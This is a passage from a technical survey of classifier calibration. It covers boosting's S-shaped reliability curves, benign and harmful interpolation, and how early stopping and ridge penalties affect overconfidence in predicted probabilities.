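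In boosting too, the direction of the coefficients approaches a maximum-margin solution, but with a different measure of length. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004), in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier*, show that boosting approximately minimizes its loss under a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients (the L1 norm). The limit loosens with each round, and on separable data the solution converges to the classifier with the largest margin relative to the L1 norm. For two points with opposite labels at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the ordinary maximum-margin solution points along (2, 1), while the L1 solution points along (1, 0) and ignores the second feature.

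### Why many rounds spoil the probabilities

Mease, Wyner and Buja (2007), in *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation*, tracked the deterioration in simulations where they knew the true probability η. In one simulation, the probability of label 1 fell gradually from 1 near the centre of a square to 0 far from it. They trained on 1,000 points, using trees with eight leaves. After five rounds, both AdaBoost and LogitBoost, a variant that minimizes log loss, gave reasonable probabilities. After 800 rounds, LogitBoost gave almost every new point a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1. AdaBoost's estimates were less extreme but were moving in the same direction. The estimated boundary between the two labels stayed fairly accurate throughout.

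Another simulation had ten features. For new inputs whose true probability was between 0.7 and 0.8, the AdaBoost score should have been between 0.42 and 0.69, but its median grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. By round 800 it had passed 6, which corresponds to a probability above 0.99999. Scores grow much more slowly under gradient descent, only logarithmically, because the steps shrink as the loss shrinks. AdaBoost rescales the example weights in every round, so α depends only on the weighted error rate. Mease and colleagues point out that we could get any estimate above one half for such inputs by choosing when to stop.

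Stopping early does not always help. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 5,000 samples, the true probability was always 0.03 or 0.97. The error rate kept falling for 800 rounds, but the probabilities were worse than a constant prediction from the first round on. With stumps instead of trees, the probabilities still got worse, but more slowly. AdaBoost and LogitBoost did much better with ten features, 5,000 samples and a lowest possible error rate of 3 per cent, showing no substantial overfitting of the probabilities by round 800. In that case, most of the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and there were enough data to tell which.

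Extreme probabilities also make it impossible to adjust decisions when one kind of error is worse than another. If missing a case of diabetes is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act on any probability above 0.1. When all predictions are near 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.1 selects the same patients as a threshold of 0.5.

Mease and colleagues estimate probabilities from boosting using only its predicted labels. They resample the training set so that a chosen threshold, say 0.9, moves to one half, and slightly perturb any duplicated points. The boosted classifier then estimates whether η is above 0.9, and repeating this for a grid of thresholds brackets η. The same idea works for hinge loss. If we weight label +1 by 1 − q and label −1 by q, the minimizer becomes sign(η − q). A single SVM therefore estimates only whether η is above q, but SVMs fitted with many values of q can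 together bracket η.

### The S-shaped reliability curve

An influential early experiment seemed to show underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including letter recognition, forest cover, particle physics and medical data. They trained each model on 4,000 cases, kept another 1,000 for recalibration, and tested on 4,366 to 35,222 others.

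SVM scores are not probabilities, so they were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with (F − min)/(max − min). For boosting, the predicted probability was the share of the weighted vote that went to label 1. The reliability diagrams of boosted trees were S-shaped on seven of the eight problems. Label 1 was rarer than predicted where the prediction was low, and more common than predicted where it was high. Almost all predictions lay in the middle of the range. On the eighth problem, a census data set, boosting did best after only four rounds, and the S appeared when it ran for more. SVMs and boosted stumps showed the same pattern as boosted trees.

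Neural networks, bagged trees (averages of trees fitted to resampled data) and logistic regression were well calibrated from the start. The logistic regression result fits the theory in the previous section, which predicts only modest overconfidence here because the problems had 16 to 200 features and at least 20 samples per feature. The neural networks were those of 2005, so their result is weak evidence about later, much larger ones.

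Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana concluded that the S shape appears to be characteristic of maximum-margin methods. The margin is part of the explanation. AdaBoost gives up some of the margin on easy examples to classify the hardest ones with as large a margin as possible, so even an obvious case gets many votes against it. But random forests, which average many randomized trees and do not maximize a margin, also showed a weaker S on several problems. Any disagreement among the voters pulls an average of votes away from 0 or 1 and towards the middle.

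### One score, two opposite errors

A boosted model can be overconfident or underconfident, depending on how we turn its score into a probability. Suppose that after many rounds the coefficients add up to 40 and an input with η = 0.9 has a score of 8. The classifiers voting for label 1 hold 24 of the 40 units of weight, so the vote share is 0.6, which is too low by 0.3. The logistic formula σ(2F) gives σ(16), or about 0.9999999, which is too high by about 0.1. Dividing by the sum of the coefficients removes the growth of the score, while the logistic formula keeps it. Neither method uses any information about how often such inputs have label 1.

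Rescaled SVM scores go wrong for a similar reason. If the scores run from −4 to 4, an input with a score of 1 gets (1 + 4)/8 = 0.625. A single outlier with a score of 9 would lower this to 0.385, which changes the predicted label if the threshold stays at one half. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana called this a poor way to scale SVM predictions and used it only as a baseline.

They measured both kinds of error in a 2005 companion paper, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, which they posted online in 2012. On the forest data, the vote shares moved away from 0 and 1 as the number of boosting rounds increased from 1 to 1,024. The logistic formula pushes the probabilities of a separating model toward 0 and 1. The next table compares the log loss on test data, averaged over the eight problems, with that of the raw vote shares. Each entry uses the best models they found among many tree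 types and numbers of rounds.

| Source of the probabilities | Boosted stumps | Boosted full trees |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic formula σ(2F) | −23% | +16% |
| Boosting with log loss instead of exponential loss | −19% | +3% |
| Sigmoid fitted to held-out data | −24% | −21% |

Stumps were too weak to separate most of these training sets, and for them the logistic formula worked about as well as a sigmoid fitted to held-out labels. Full trees could separate the data, and for them the formula gave worse probabilities than the vote shares it replaced. Training full trees with log loss did not help either. We should expect this if separation is the cause, because both losses identify η in the population but neither has a finite minimizer on separable data. The held-out sigmoid worked for both stumps and full trees because it was fitted to labels that the trees had not been fitted to. The full trees'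 scores evidently still ranked inputs well.

These experiments predate XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, now the dominant libraries for boosted trees. For two-class problems, these libraries' standard classifiers minimize log loss and pass the score through a sigmoid, so they should not be expected to produce the S-shaped curve of the vote shares. They are more likely to be overconfident, particularly with deep trees, many rounds and noisy labels. How overconfident they are at current settings has to be measured separately, because the libraries also take smaller steps and can penalize large leaf values, both of which slow the growth of the scores.

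## When interpolation gives good labels and bad probabilities, and when it does not

Boosted full trees can fit every noisy training label and still rank new inputs well. Overfitting is called benign when a classifier fits noisy labels perfectly but its error rate on new data still approaches the lowest possible rate as the sample grows. It is tempered if the error rate settles above that minimum by an amount that shrinks with the label noise, and catastrophic if the gap stays large even when there is very little noise. These terms describe only the accuracy of the predicted labels, so a classifier with benign overfitting can have good or bad probabilities.

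*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five learners trained on 4,096 examples. Each input has one informative feature with eight values and 16 irrelevant binary features, and the lowest possible error rate is 15 per cent. All five learners fit nearly every training label, but the amounts by which their error rates exceed that minimum differ widely.

| Learner | Excess error (percentage points) |
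|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou constructed the first learner to show how fitting noise can be harmless. It stores the training set as a lookup table and, for any other input, predicts the majority label among training examples with the same value of the informative feature. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so the memorized labels rarely affect a new prediction.

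### How a linear classifier absorbs noise

In a linear classifier, irrelevant features can act like a look-up table. In high dimensions, the irrelevant parts of two inputs are almost orthogonal, so adding a small multiple of one training input to the weights changes that input's logit a lot and the logits of other inputs very little.

Chatterji and Long use this effect to prove the bound given earlier, r + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d), for two clouds of points centred at μ and −μ with a fraction r of corrupted labels. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ under four conditions, where C is a large constant:

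- r ≤ 1/C
- n ≥ C ln(1/δ)
- d ≥ C·max(‖μ‖²n, n² ln(n/δ))
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C ln(n/δ).

An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt. The main step of the proof shows that, during gradient descent, the losses of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so no mislabelled example can dominate the weights. For example, if there are n³ features and n^1.8 of them are equally informative, the second term of the bound falls like exp(−c·n^0.6).

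Interpolation gives good labels only if the signal is strong enough relative to the number of irrelevant features. In a simulation with 100 training examples and 5 per cent label noise, Chatterji and Long kept 100 weakly informative features and added irrelevant ones. As they added more, the test error first fell and then rose.

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, calculate the error exactly in the proportional regime. They assume Gaussian inputs, a covariance matrix with eigenvalues between two positive limits, and labels that depend on one linear combination of the features. In the simplest case, the features are independent with variance 1. Let G be the true logit divided by its standard deviation, Y = ±1 the label, and Z an independent standard normal variable. If c is the cosine of the angle between the maximum-margin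 and true directions, the error rate tends to

P(cYG + √(1 − c²)·Z ≤ 0).

The limiting margin κ is the largest value for which some c between 0 and 1 satisfies

E[(κ − cYG − √(1 − c²)·Z)₊²] ≤ (d/n)(1 − c²),

and that c is the cosine. The left side is the average squared shortfall from the margin κ, and the right side is how much of it the irrelevant directions can make up.

Overfitting harms accuracy in this case. When the true logit has a standard deviation of 2, the lowest possible error rate is about 22 per cent, but the formulas give about 45 per cent with ten features per sample and 48.5 per cent with a hundred. As d/n grows, the error tends to 50 per cent even though the margin keeps growing. The result depends on the covariance. For features that imitate a neural network's random first layer, Montanari and colleagues find that the error falls as the network gets wider.

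### When every training point is a support vector

*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) shows that with enough dimensions, the choice of training loss stops affecting the direction of the weights. Training on log loss moves the weights toward the direction of ŵ, the shortest vector that gives every training example a signed logit of at least 1 (exactly 1 for support vectors). Gradient descent on squared loss, starting from zero, converges to the shortest vector with w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i. If all training points are support vectors, the two vectors are the same.

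The squared-loss solution has the form Σ aᵢxᵢ, and it equals ŵ if every product yᵢaᵢ is positive, because a negative product would mean that raising that example's signed logit above 1 shortens the vector. With d independent features of variance 1, xᵢ·xᵢ is about d, while xᵢ·xⱼ is of order √d for two different examples. Each yᵢaᵢ is therefore about 1/d, with a relative error of order √(n/d). The largest of n such errors is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size, which suggests that all the products are positive once d exceeds about 2n ln n.

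Muthukumar and colleagues prove that

d > 10n ln n + n − 1

is enough, with probability at least 1 − 2/n. For 1,000 examples, this means about 70,000 features. The result holds for any fixed labelling, including one chosen by coin tosses. Log loss, hinge loss with a vanishing penalty, and squared loss then all lead to the same direction and the same predicted labels. The lengths still differ: squared loss stops at signed scores of exactly 1, while log loss makes them grow without limit.

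### Signal shrinkage

That direction can be good for labels even if the scores are almost zero on new inputs. Suppose the true score is a standard normal variable U that depends on a single feature. The fitted score on a new input is then

F = S·U + K·V,

where V is an independent standard normal variable. Muthukumar and colleagues call S the survival of the signal and K the contamination from other features. They derive two error formulas:

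- squared error in the score = (1 − S)² + K²
- probability of getting the sign of U wrong = 1/2 − arctan(S/K)/π.

The first is small only if S is close to 1 and K is close to 0. The second is small if the ratio S/K is large, so S and K can both tend to zero as long as K does so faster.

Their main theorem gives a case where interpolation produces good labels but bad probabilities. The data have d = n^p features, with p > 1, of which n^r are favoured, with r < 1. Each favoured feature has variance d·n^(−q−r), where q controls how much the favoured features stand out, and the others have a variance of about 1. The true score depends on one favoured feature.

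| Range of q | Predicted signs | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 − r | Correct in the limit | Correct in the limit |
| From 1 − r to 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | Correct in the limit | Shrink to zero |
| Above 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | No better than chance | Shrink to zero |

The scores in the last column come from fitting noiseless real-valued scores, so the theorem is not directly about η. Fitting ±1 labels multiplies the survival by a further √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and flipping a fraction ν of the labels multiplies it by 1 − 2ν. Neither factor changes the boundaries between the ranges. In the middle range, S and K both go to zero, so the squared-loss probability (1 + F)/2 goes to one half for every new input.

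For a numerical example, take 1,000 training examples with one relevant feature of variance 10,000 and 100 million irrelevant features of variance 1. The label is the sign of the relevant feature, except that noise flips 10 per cent of labels, so η is 0.9 or 0.1. The irrelevant parts of the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with squared length D = 10⁸. Solving the equations for the coefficients aᵢ gives

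S ≈ 0.8 × 0.80 × λn/(D + λn),

where λ is the variance of the relevant feature. This gives S ≈ 0.058 and K ≈ 0.003. The classifier fits every training label and is wrong on 11.3 per cent of new ones, close to the minimum of 10.

All training points are support vectors here, so log loss leads to the same direction. If the training examples have signed logits of size L, a new input has a logit of about L·F. Reaching L takes on the order of e^L gradient steps. The table shows the predicted probability for a new input whose relevant feature is one standard deviation above zero and whose true probability is 0.9. The last column repeats the calculation for a relevant feature with variance 50,000, which raises S to 0.21.

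| Training | Gradient steps | Prediction, variance 10,000 | Prediction, variance 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | to convergence | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Log loss, L = 7 | about 10³ | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Log loss, L = 14 | about 10⁶ | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Log loss, L = 38 | about 10¹⁶ | 0.90 | 0.9997 |
| Log loss, L = 100 | about 10⁴³ | 0.997 | almost 1 |

The same direction can therefore give probabilities near 0.5 or near 1. With the weaker signal, squared loss gives 52 per cent average confidence and 89 per cent accuracy, so the calibration error is about 0.36. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.008 because all outputs are close to 0.5, and a constant output of 0.5 is calibrated when both labels are equally common.

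Log loss ends at the opposite extreme, with CE tending to the test error rate of 0.113. But logits on new inputs grow only like S·ln t, so a strongly shrunk signal can leave the classifier underconfident for any feasible training time. The limit in Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues still holds, but it may be irrelevant to a model trained in practice. With the stronger signal, the classifier is already overconfident for this input after a million steps.

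### Interpolating averages that recover η

A classifier can fit every training label and still give good probabilities. We could change Nikolaou's look-up learner to output the label frequency instead of the majority label for inputs outside the table. It would still fit the training set, and each frequency would come from about 512 examples, so its typical error would be at most 0.02.

A less artificial example is an old method of averaging labels, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. With labels 0 and 1 and weights that fall as a power of the distance, it predicts

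f(x) = Σ Yᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−β) / Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖^(−β).

As x approaches a training point, that point's weight grows without limit, so f fits every training label. *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir, 2025) cites a 1998 theorem by Luc Devroye and co-authors that when β = d, a case called the Hilbert kernel, the predicted labels approach the best possible ones.

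The probabilities converge too. The distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour grows roughly like i^(1/d), so the neighbour's weight is proportional to i^(−β/d). When β = d, the relative weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about ln n.

1. For any a below 1, the nearest n^a neighbours hold a share of about a of the total weight. They are a vanishing fraction of the sample, so they get closer and closer to x. If η is continuous at x, their average η tends to η(x). Since a can be as close to 1 as we like, the expected prediction tends to η(x).
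2. The nearest neighbour typically has a share of only about 1/ln n. As this share shrinks, the noise in individual labels averages out.

At a typical new input, f(x) therefore tends to η(x), although f is exactly 0 or 1 at every training point. Squared CE is never larger than the probability error, so CE also goes to zero. The Hilbert kernel's outputs are extreme only close to training points, whereas a linear classifier trained on log loss can fit the training labels this closely only by making its weights large, which affects its logits everywhere.

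Convergence is very slow. With 10,000 samples, roughly one new input in ten is so close to one training point that this point gets more than half the weight. Label noise adds about η(1 − η)/ln n to the probability error, mostly at these inputs. For η = 0.8, this is 0.017, and halving it requires squaring the sample size.

Other exponents fail, as Barzilai and colleagues prove for predicted labels. The next table gives approximate weights for 10,000 samples.

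| Exponent β | Share of nearest neighbour | Share of nearest 100 | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/2 | 0.5% | 9% | Catastrophic |
| d | 10% | 53% | Benign |
| 2d | 61% | 99% | Tempered |

If β is above d, a fixed number of neighbours effectively determines the prediction however large the sample, so label noise never averages out. The error relative to the clean labels is at most proportional to the rate of flipped labels, up to logarithmic factors. For very large β, the method becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which outputs only 0 or 1. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, this rule is wrong on about 18 per cent of new labels, so its CE is about 0.18.

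If β is below d, distant points have too much influence. At β = d/2, half the weight lies outside the nearest quarter of the sample. For some target functions, the error then stays above a positive constant even with almost no label noise.

### A lower bound for every linear interpolator

Theorem 4.2 of Wu and colleagues appears to contradict benign overfitting in linear models. Under its assumptions, with high probability, every linear classifier that fits the training set has an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n). The theorem assumes that the data follow a logistic model whose signal strength lies between two positive constants. It also assumes that, once the inputs are rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction, the true weights involve only k coordinates, and that n is at least a constant times k ln k. Finally, the number of dimensions d (the rank of the covariance matrix) must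 lie between two constant multiples of n ln n.

The proof compares how many labels need correcting with how many dimensions are available to correct them.

1. Whatever weights the classifier puts on the k relevant coordinates, label noise leaves a constant fraction of the training points clearly on the wrong side.
2. The irrelevant coordinates must correct all these points. Unit-length weights on d irrelevant coordinates can give about n arbitrarily labelled points a margin of at most order √(d/n). If the relevant weights have length one, the irrelevant weights must therefore have a length of at least order √(n/d).
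3. This turns the weights away from the true direction by an angle θ, with θ² at least of order n/d. The additional mistakes occur near the true boundary, where labels are nearly coin tosses, so the excess error is of order θ².

This argument gives an excess error of order n/d, which is 1/ln n in the stated setting. The February 2025 version of the proof gets the larger rate 1/√(ln n) because it wrongly bounds 1 − 1/√(1 + x) below by a multiple of √x, when the expression is only about x/2 for small x. The larger rate cannot be right for large n, because some interpolators do better. One of them adds to the true weights the shortest vector of irrelevant weights that corrects the misclassified training points, and its excess error is of order n/d.

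Even after the correction, an interpolating classifier in this setting needs at least exp(c/ε) examples, for some constant c, to get an excess error below ε. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many under weak conditions.

The benign results assume many more dimensions, which makes the unavoidable cost n/d much smaller.

| Setting | Dimensions | Order of n/d |
|---|---|---|
| Montanari and colleagues | fixed multiple of n | constant |
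| Wu and colleagues, Theorem 4.2 | about n ln n | 1/ln n |
| Muthukumar and colleagues | n^p with p > 1 | n^(1 − p) |
| Chatterji and Long | at least of order n² ln n | at most 1/(n ln n) |

Extra dimensions reduce the excess error of the best interpolator, but training may not find it. The maximum-margin solution gets close to the true direction only if the signal stands out, through favoured features in one model and widely separated clouds in the other. Montanari and colleagues found that adding dimensions makes the maximum-margin solution worse when the features are independent with equal variance and the signal strength is fixed. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, in their setting, its excess error need not go to zero.

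### Experiments with noisy labels

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, tested the role of dimension in linear models and neural networks. They first proved a result for two Gaussian clouds with d/n fixed at a value R above 1 and clouds far enough apart. Without label noise, the error of the maximum-margin classifier goes to zero as n grows. If noise flips a fraction ρ of the training labels, its error on clean labels stays above

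min(0.023, (ρ/(cR))·exp(−cR/ρ)),

where c is a constant. This bound does not depend on n, but it falls as R grows. In simulations with 40 per cent of labels flipped, linear classifiers trained to the end overfitted harmfully when d was only moderately larger than n. The same models did well on noiseless data.

The neural network experiments showed a similar pattern. On the original CIFAR-10 labels, an 18-layer residual network (ResNet) fitted the training set without losing validation performance. Wen and colleagues then flipped between 10 and 60 per cent of the labels at random and trained for 200 epochs. Validation accuracy rose at first and then fell, more sharply with more noise. With 20 per cent noise, they varied the network's width by a factor of four. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the final accuracy rose with width, especially among the narrower networks.

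They measured accuracy rather than calibration. If the final networks were almost certain of their predictions, their calibration error was close to their error rate, so greater width would have improved calibration only by reducing the number of mistakes.

Nikolaou's 2026 method for identifying harmful interpolators needs no held-out labels. It measures how much the predicted label at a new input changes when the model is trained on a different sample. This measure correctly ranks the five learners at the start of this section. On 15 real data sets with label noise, choosing the model with the least variation gave a shortfall from the best candidate 60 per cent smaller than ordinary holdout validation did. The measure uses only predicted labels, so it can't distinguish a model that outputs 0.53 from one that outputs 0.997.

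## Early stopping and regularization

A separating classifier gives extreme probabilities because its weights are large, so one remedy is to keep them small by stopping gradient descent early, penalizing large weights, or changing the loss so that each training logit has a finite optimum. All of these reduce overconfidence, but the right size for the weights depends on the true probabilities, which we can't determine from a training set that the model can fit perfectly.

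### From log loss to probabilities and labels

Wu and colleagues first show that a low log loss on new data guarantees good probabilities and good labels. Suppose the labels follow a logistic model, so that the true weights w\* have the lowest possible expected log loss. A classifier's excess log loss is the amount by which it exceeds this minimum, and its excess error is defined in the same way for the error rate. For any weights,

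excess error ≤ 2√(probability error) ≤ √2·√(excess log loss).

The first inequality holds because a classifier does worse than the best one only where its prediction f and η are on opposite sides of one half. At such an input, the additional chance of a mistake is 2|η − 1/2|, which is at most 2|η − f|. The average of |η − f| is at most the square root of the probability error. The second inequality follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the excess log loss at each input is at least 2(f − η)².

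An excess log loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees a probability error of at most 0.01 and an excess error of at most 0.2. The calibration error (CE) is then at most 0.1, since squared CE never exceeds the probability error. A small excess error does not guarantee a small log loss, however. In the earlier two-point example, the excess error stays at zero while the log loss grows without limit.

### Why early iterates stay short

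Let L̂(w) be the average training log loss and w_t the weights at training time t, the number of steps times the step size. If the steps are small enough, then for every fixed vector u,

‖w_t − u‖²/(2t) + L̂(w_t) ≤ L̂(u) + ‖u‖²/(2t).

The proof follows the squared distance between the weights and u during one step of size s.

1. The step changes this squared distance by 2s·∇L̂(w)·(u − w) + s²‖∇L̂(w)‖².
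2. Because the loss is convex, the first term is at most 2s(L̂(u) − L̂(w)).
3. A small enough step lowers the loss by at least (s/2)‖∇L̂(w)‖², so the second term is at most 2s times the drop in loss.
4. Together, the squared distance changes by at most 2s(L̂(u) − L̂(w′)), where w′ is the new weight vector. Adding up the steps from w = 0, and using the fact that the loss never rises, gives the lemma.

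Step 4 shows that the weights get no further from u while their training loss is above that of u. They start at distance ‖u‖ from u, so their length stays at most 2‖u‖ during that time. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves the same inequality for any smooth convex loss and extends it to other descent methods.

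We can choose u = w\*, the true weights. Their training loss is close to their expected loss, which is positive when labels are noisy. On separable data, gradient descent drives the training loss toward zero, so at some finite time it falls to the training loss of w\*. If we stop there, the learned weights fit the training data at least as well as w\* does and are not much more than twice as long.

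### Two bounds on the excess log loss

In infinitely many dimensions, w\* can have infinite length even if the true logit has a finite variance. Theorem 3.1 of Wu and colleagues therefore uses a shortened vector u_k, which keeps only the k directions that contribute most to the variance of the true logit. Descent stops when its training loss reaches that of u_k. If L(w) is the expected log loss, the excess log loss of the stopped weights is the sum of four differences:

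- L(w_t) − L̂(w_t), the gap between expected and training loss
- L̂(w_t) − L̂(u_k), which is at most zero because of the stopping rule
- L̂(u_k) − L(u_k), the same kind of gap for u_k
- L(u_k) − L(w\*), the cost of the directions left out.

Short weights matter for the first and third differences. For all weights of length up to W at once, the gap between training and expected loss is at most of order W√(tr(Σ)/n), up to logarithmic factors, where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features. The last difference is at most half the variance of the omitted part of the true logit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess log loss is therefore at most a constant times

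ln(n/δ)·√(max(1, tr(Σ)‖u_k‖²)/n) + ‖w\* − u_k‖²_Σ.

If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms go to zero. Suitably stopped gradient descent therefore approaches the true probabilities for every logistic model of this kind with finite signal strength, even in infinitely many dimensions. By Theorem 4.1, gradient descent without early stopping cannot do this if the training data are separable.

Theorem 3.2 gives a faster rate when w\* has finite length and descent stops at the training loss of w\* itself. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features, rotated so that they are uncorrelated. For any k, the excess log loss is at most a constant times

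‖w\*‖·(k/n + √((v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)/n)),

plus a term of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors when ‖w\*‖ and the total variance are fixed.

When the d features are independent with variance 1 and w\* has moderate fixed length, the first theorem gives a rate of √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The second theorem, with k = d, gives d/n up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best possible rate in this classical setting. For 100 features and 10,000 samples, the two rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

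Neither rate is useful when d exceeds n. In that case, the theorems help only if most features have small variances. If the i-th variance is i^(−a) with a > 1 and w\* has finite length, Theorem 3.2 can give a rate of n^(−a/(1+a)) in any dimension. For a = 2, the rate is n^(−2/3), so using eight times as many samples divides the bound by four.

Wu and colleagues simulated such a case with d = 2,000 features and n = 1,000 examples. The i-th feature had variance i^(−2). The first 100 true weights were 1, and the rest were 0. With these settings, the true logit has a standard deviation of about 1.28, and the lowest possible error rate is about 29 per cent. The excess log loss and the excess error both fell to small values early in training. Both rose again as gradient descent approached interpolation, although the training loss kept falling.

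### The stopping time depends on the true weights

Both stopping rules compare the training loss with the loss of the true weights or a shortened version of them. The true weights are unknown in practice, so Wu and colleagues describe their theorems as guarantees for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm.

The theorems still show that the path of gradient descent contains a good classifier. The point on the path with the lowest expected log loss is at least as good as the one in the theorem, and we can look for it by measuring log loss on held-out labels. How close we get depends on the number of held-out labels.

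Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, also need information about the true model to decide when to stop. They study two Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with covariance Σ and a fraction r of labels flipped. The best linear classifier points in the direction of Σ⁻¹μ, and their rule stops descent once the weights are four times as long as this vector. If the variance of the i-th feature falls like i^(−2), the excess error falls like n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. No method can achieve a better worst-case rate for this class of problems.

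By contrast, when d is of order n ln n, every linear interpolator has an excess error of at least order 1/ln n. This bound agrees with the corrected rate for Theorem 4.2 in the previous section and no longer requires the signal to involve only a few features. In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10 per cent of labels flipped, the excess error fell and then rose along the path.

These results concern labels, and the same stopping time need not give good probabilities. With flipped labels, the true probability is

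η(x) = r + (1 − 2r)·σ(2μᵀΣ⁻¹x),

which stays between 0.1 and 0.9 when r = 0.1. A logistic model has no such limits, so even with the best weights it is overconfident far from the boundary.

### Early stopping compared with a ridge penalty

Ridge regularization penalizes the squared length of the weights by minimizing L̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². For any λ > 0, this objective has a finite minimizer u_λ, even on separable data. As λ falls to zero, u_λ follows a path similar to that of gradient descent.

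The lemma makes this precise if we set λ = 1/t. With u = u_λ, it states that

(λ/2)‖w_t − u_λ‖² + L̂(w_t) ≤ L̂(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖².

Because u_λ minimizes the penalized loss, which curves upwards at least as fast as the penalty, we also have

L̂(u_λ) + (λ/2)‖u_λ‖² + (λ/2)‖w_t − u_λ‖² ≤ L̂(w_t) + (λ/2)‖w_t‖².

Adding the two inequalities gives ‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2, so the angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the length of w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u_λ. Wu and colleagues prove this for every smooth convex loss and every stopping time, and use it to extend their upper bounds to ridge.

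These limits are too wide to convert a good stopping time into a good penalty. In the two-point example, stopping at t = 4.4 gives the correct probability of 0.80, but ridge with λ = 1/4.4 gives 0.75. The two methods can agree more closely in practice. Paik and colleagues found similar training losses, test losses and weights in experiments with linear, logistic and Poisson regression, with and without overparameterization.

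On separable data, both paths converge to the maximum-margin direction, so the angle between them goes to zero. If the support vectors that determine the maximum-margin solution span the same space as all the training inputs, we can also match each stopping time with a penalty so that the distance between the two weight vectors goes to zero, even though both grow without limit.

Wu and colleagues give an example where the distance between the paths keeps growing. Two points, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), have label +1, with 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. The first point alone determines the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0). The second weight still grows roughly as the logarithm of the first on both paths, but it is smaller on the ridge path by an amount of order ln ln‖w‖. No choice of penalties removes this difference. It is very small, since ln ln‖w‖ is only 2.6 when ‖w‖ is one million, and by then both classifiers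 already give extreme probabilities.

### Choosing the penalty by error or by loss

A ridge penalty can also shorten the weights so much that the classifier becomes underconfident. In the earlier example with ‖w\*‖ = 2 and cos θ = 0.8, weights of length 4 were overconfident and weights of length 1.28 were nearly calibrated. At length 0.64, about 99 per cent of inputs with a prediction of 0.9 have label 1. In practice, the penalty also changes the weights' direction, but Clarté and colleagues find the same progression from overconfidence to underconfidence in their exact formulas for logistic regression on probit labels.

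They compare two common ways of choosing λ: minimizing the error rate on validation data (λ_error) and minimizing the log loss on it (λ_loss). In their setting, the two choices give nearly the same test error and test loss, but calibration differs more. At a predicted probability of 0.75, λ_loss is significantly less overconfident for most sample ratios and noise levels, and mildly underconfident when there are few samples per feature. But with many samples per feature and noisy labels, λ_error is less overconfident.

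The usual advantage of λ_loss is plausible because the length of the weights affects log loss but not the error rate, which depends only on their direction. Better calibration did not always make individual probabilities more accurate. Among inputs with a prediction of 0.75, the Bayes-optimal probabilities varied more under λ_loss than under λ_error.

### Double descent in calibration

In ordinary logistic regression, the number of parameters equals the number of input features, so we cannot change one without the other. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separate the two with a random-features model, a neural network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. They kept two samples per input feature and varied the width of the hidden layer.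 The lowest possible error rate was 33.2 per cent.

With almost no regularization penalty, test error rose to a peak near the width at which the training data became separable, then fell as the network grew wider, a pattern called double descent. Overconfidence followed the same pattern, so adding parameters beyond the peak improved calibration. At a predicted probability of 0.75, the gap between prediction and label frequency peaked at 0.25, the value for a prediction that carries no information about the label.

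This improvement requires a small positive penalty. With no penalty, the weights would grow without limit at every width beyond the threshold, and the gap would stay at 0.25. A wider network can fit the training labels with a larger margin, which probably explains why the same small penalty leaves it less overconfident.

Choosing λ to minimize the error rate removed the peak in test error but not the peak in calibration error, and the classifier remained overconfident. Choosing λ to minimize log loss gave better calibration and a slightly higher error rate. The classifier tuned by log loss went from overconfident to underconfident as the width increased.

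Before recalibration, an empirical Bayes method gave the best-calibrated probabilities. It averages predictions over many possible output weights and chooses the λ that makes the training labels most probable. Its calibration gap stayed close to zero and showed no peak, and its error rate was close to that of λ_loss. In this model, the penalty that predicted labels most accurately therefore did not give the best probabilities, although recalibrating the λ_error classifier largely removed this conflict.

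### A bound on smooth calibration error

The previous results assume a particular distribution of inputs and labels. Fujisawa and Futami instead seek a bound for any distribution, using the smooth calibration error (smCE). They consider predictors f trained to minimize the average squared loss plus λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is a norm that measures the complexity of f. Under two assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

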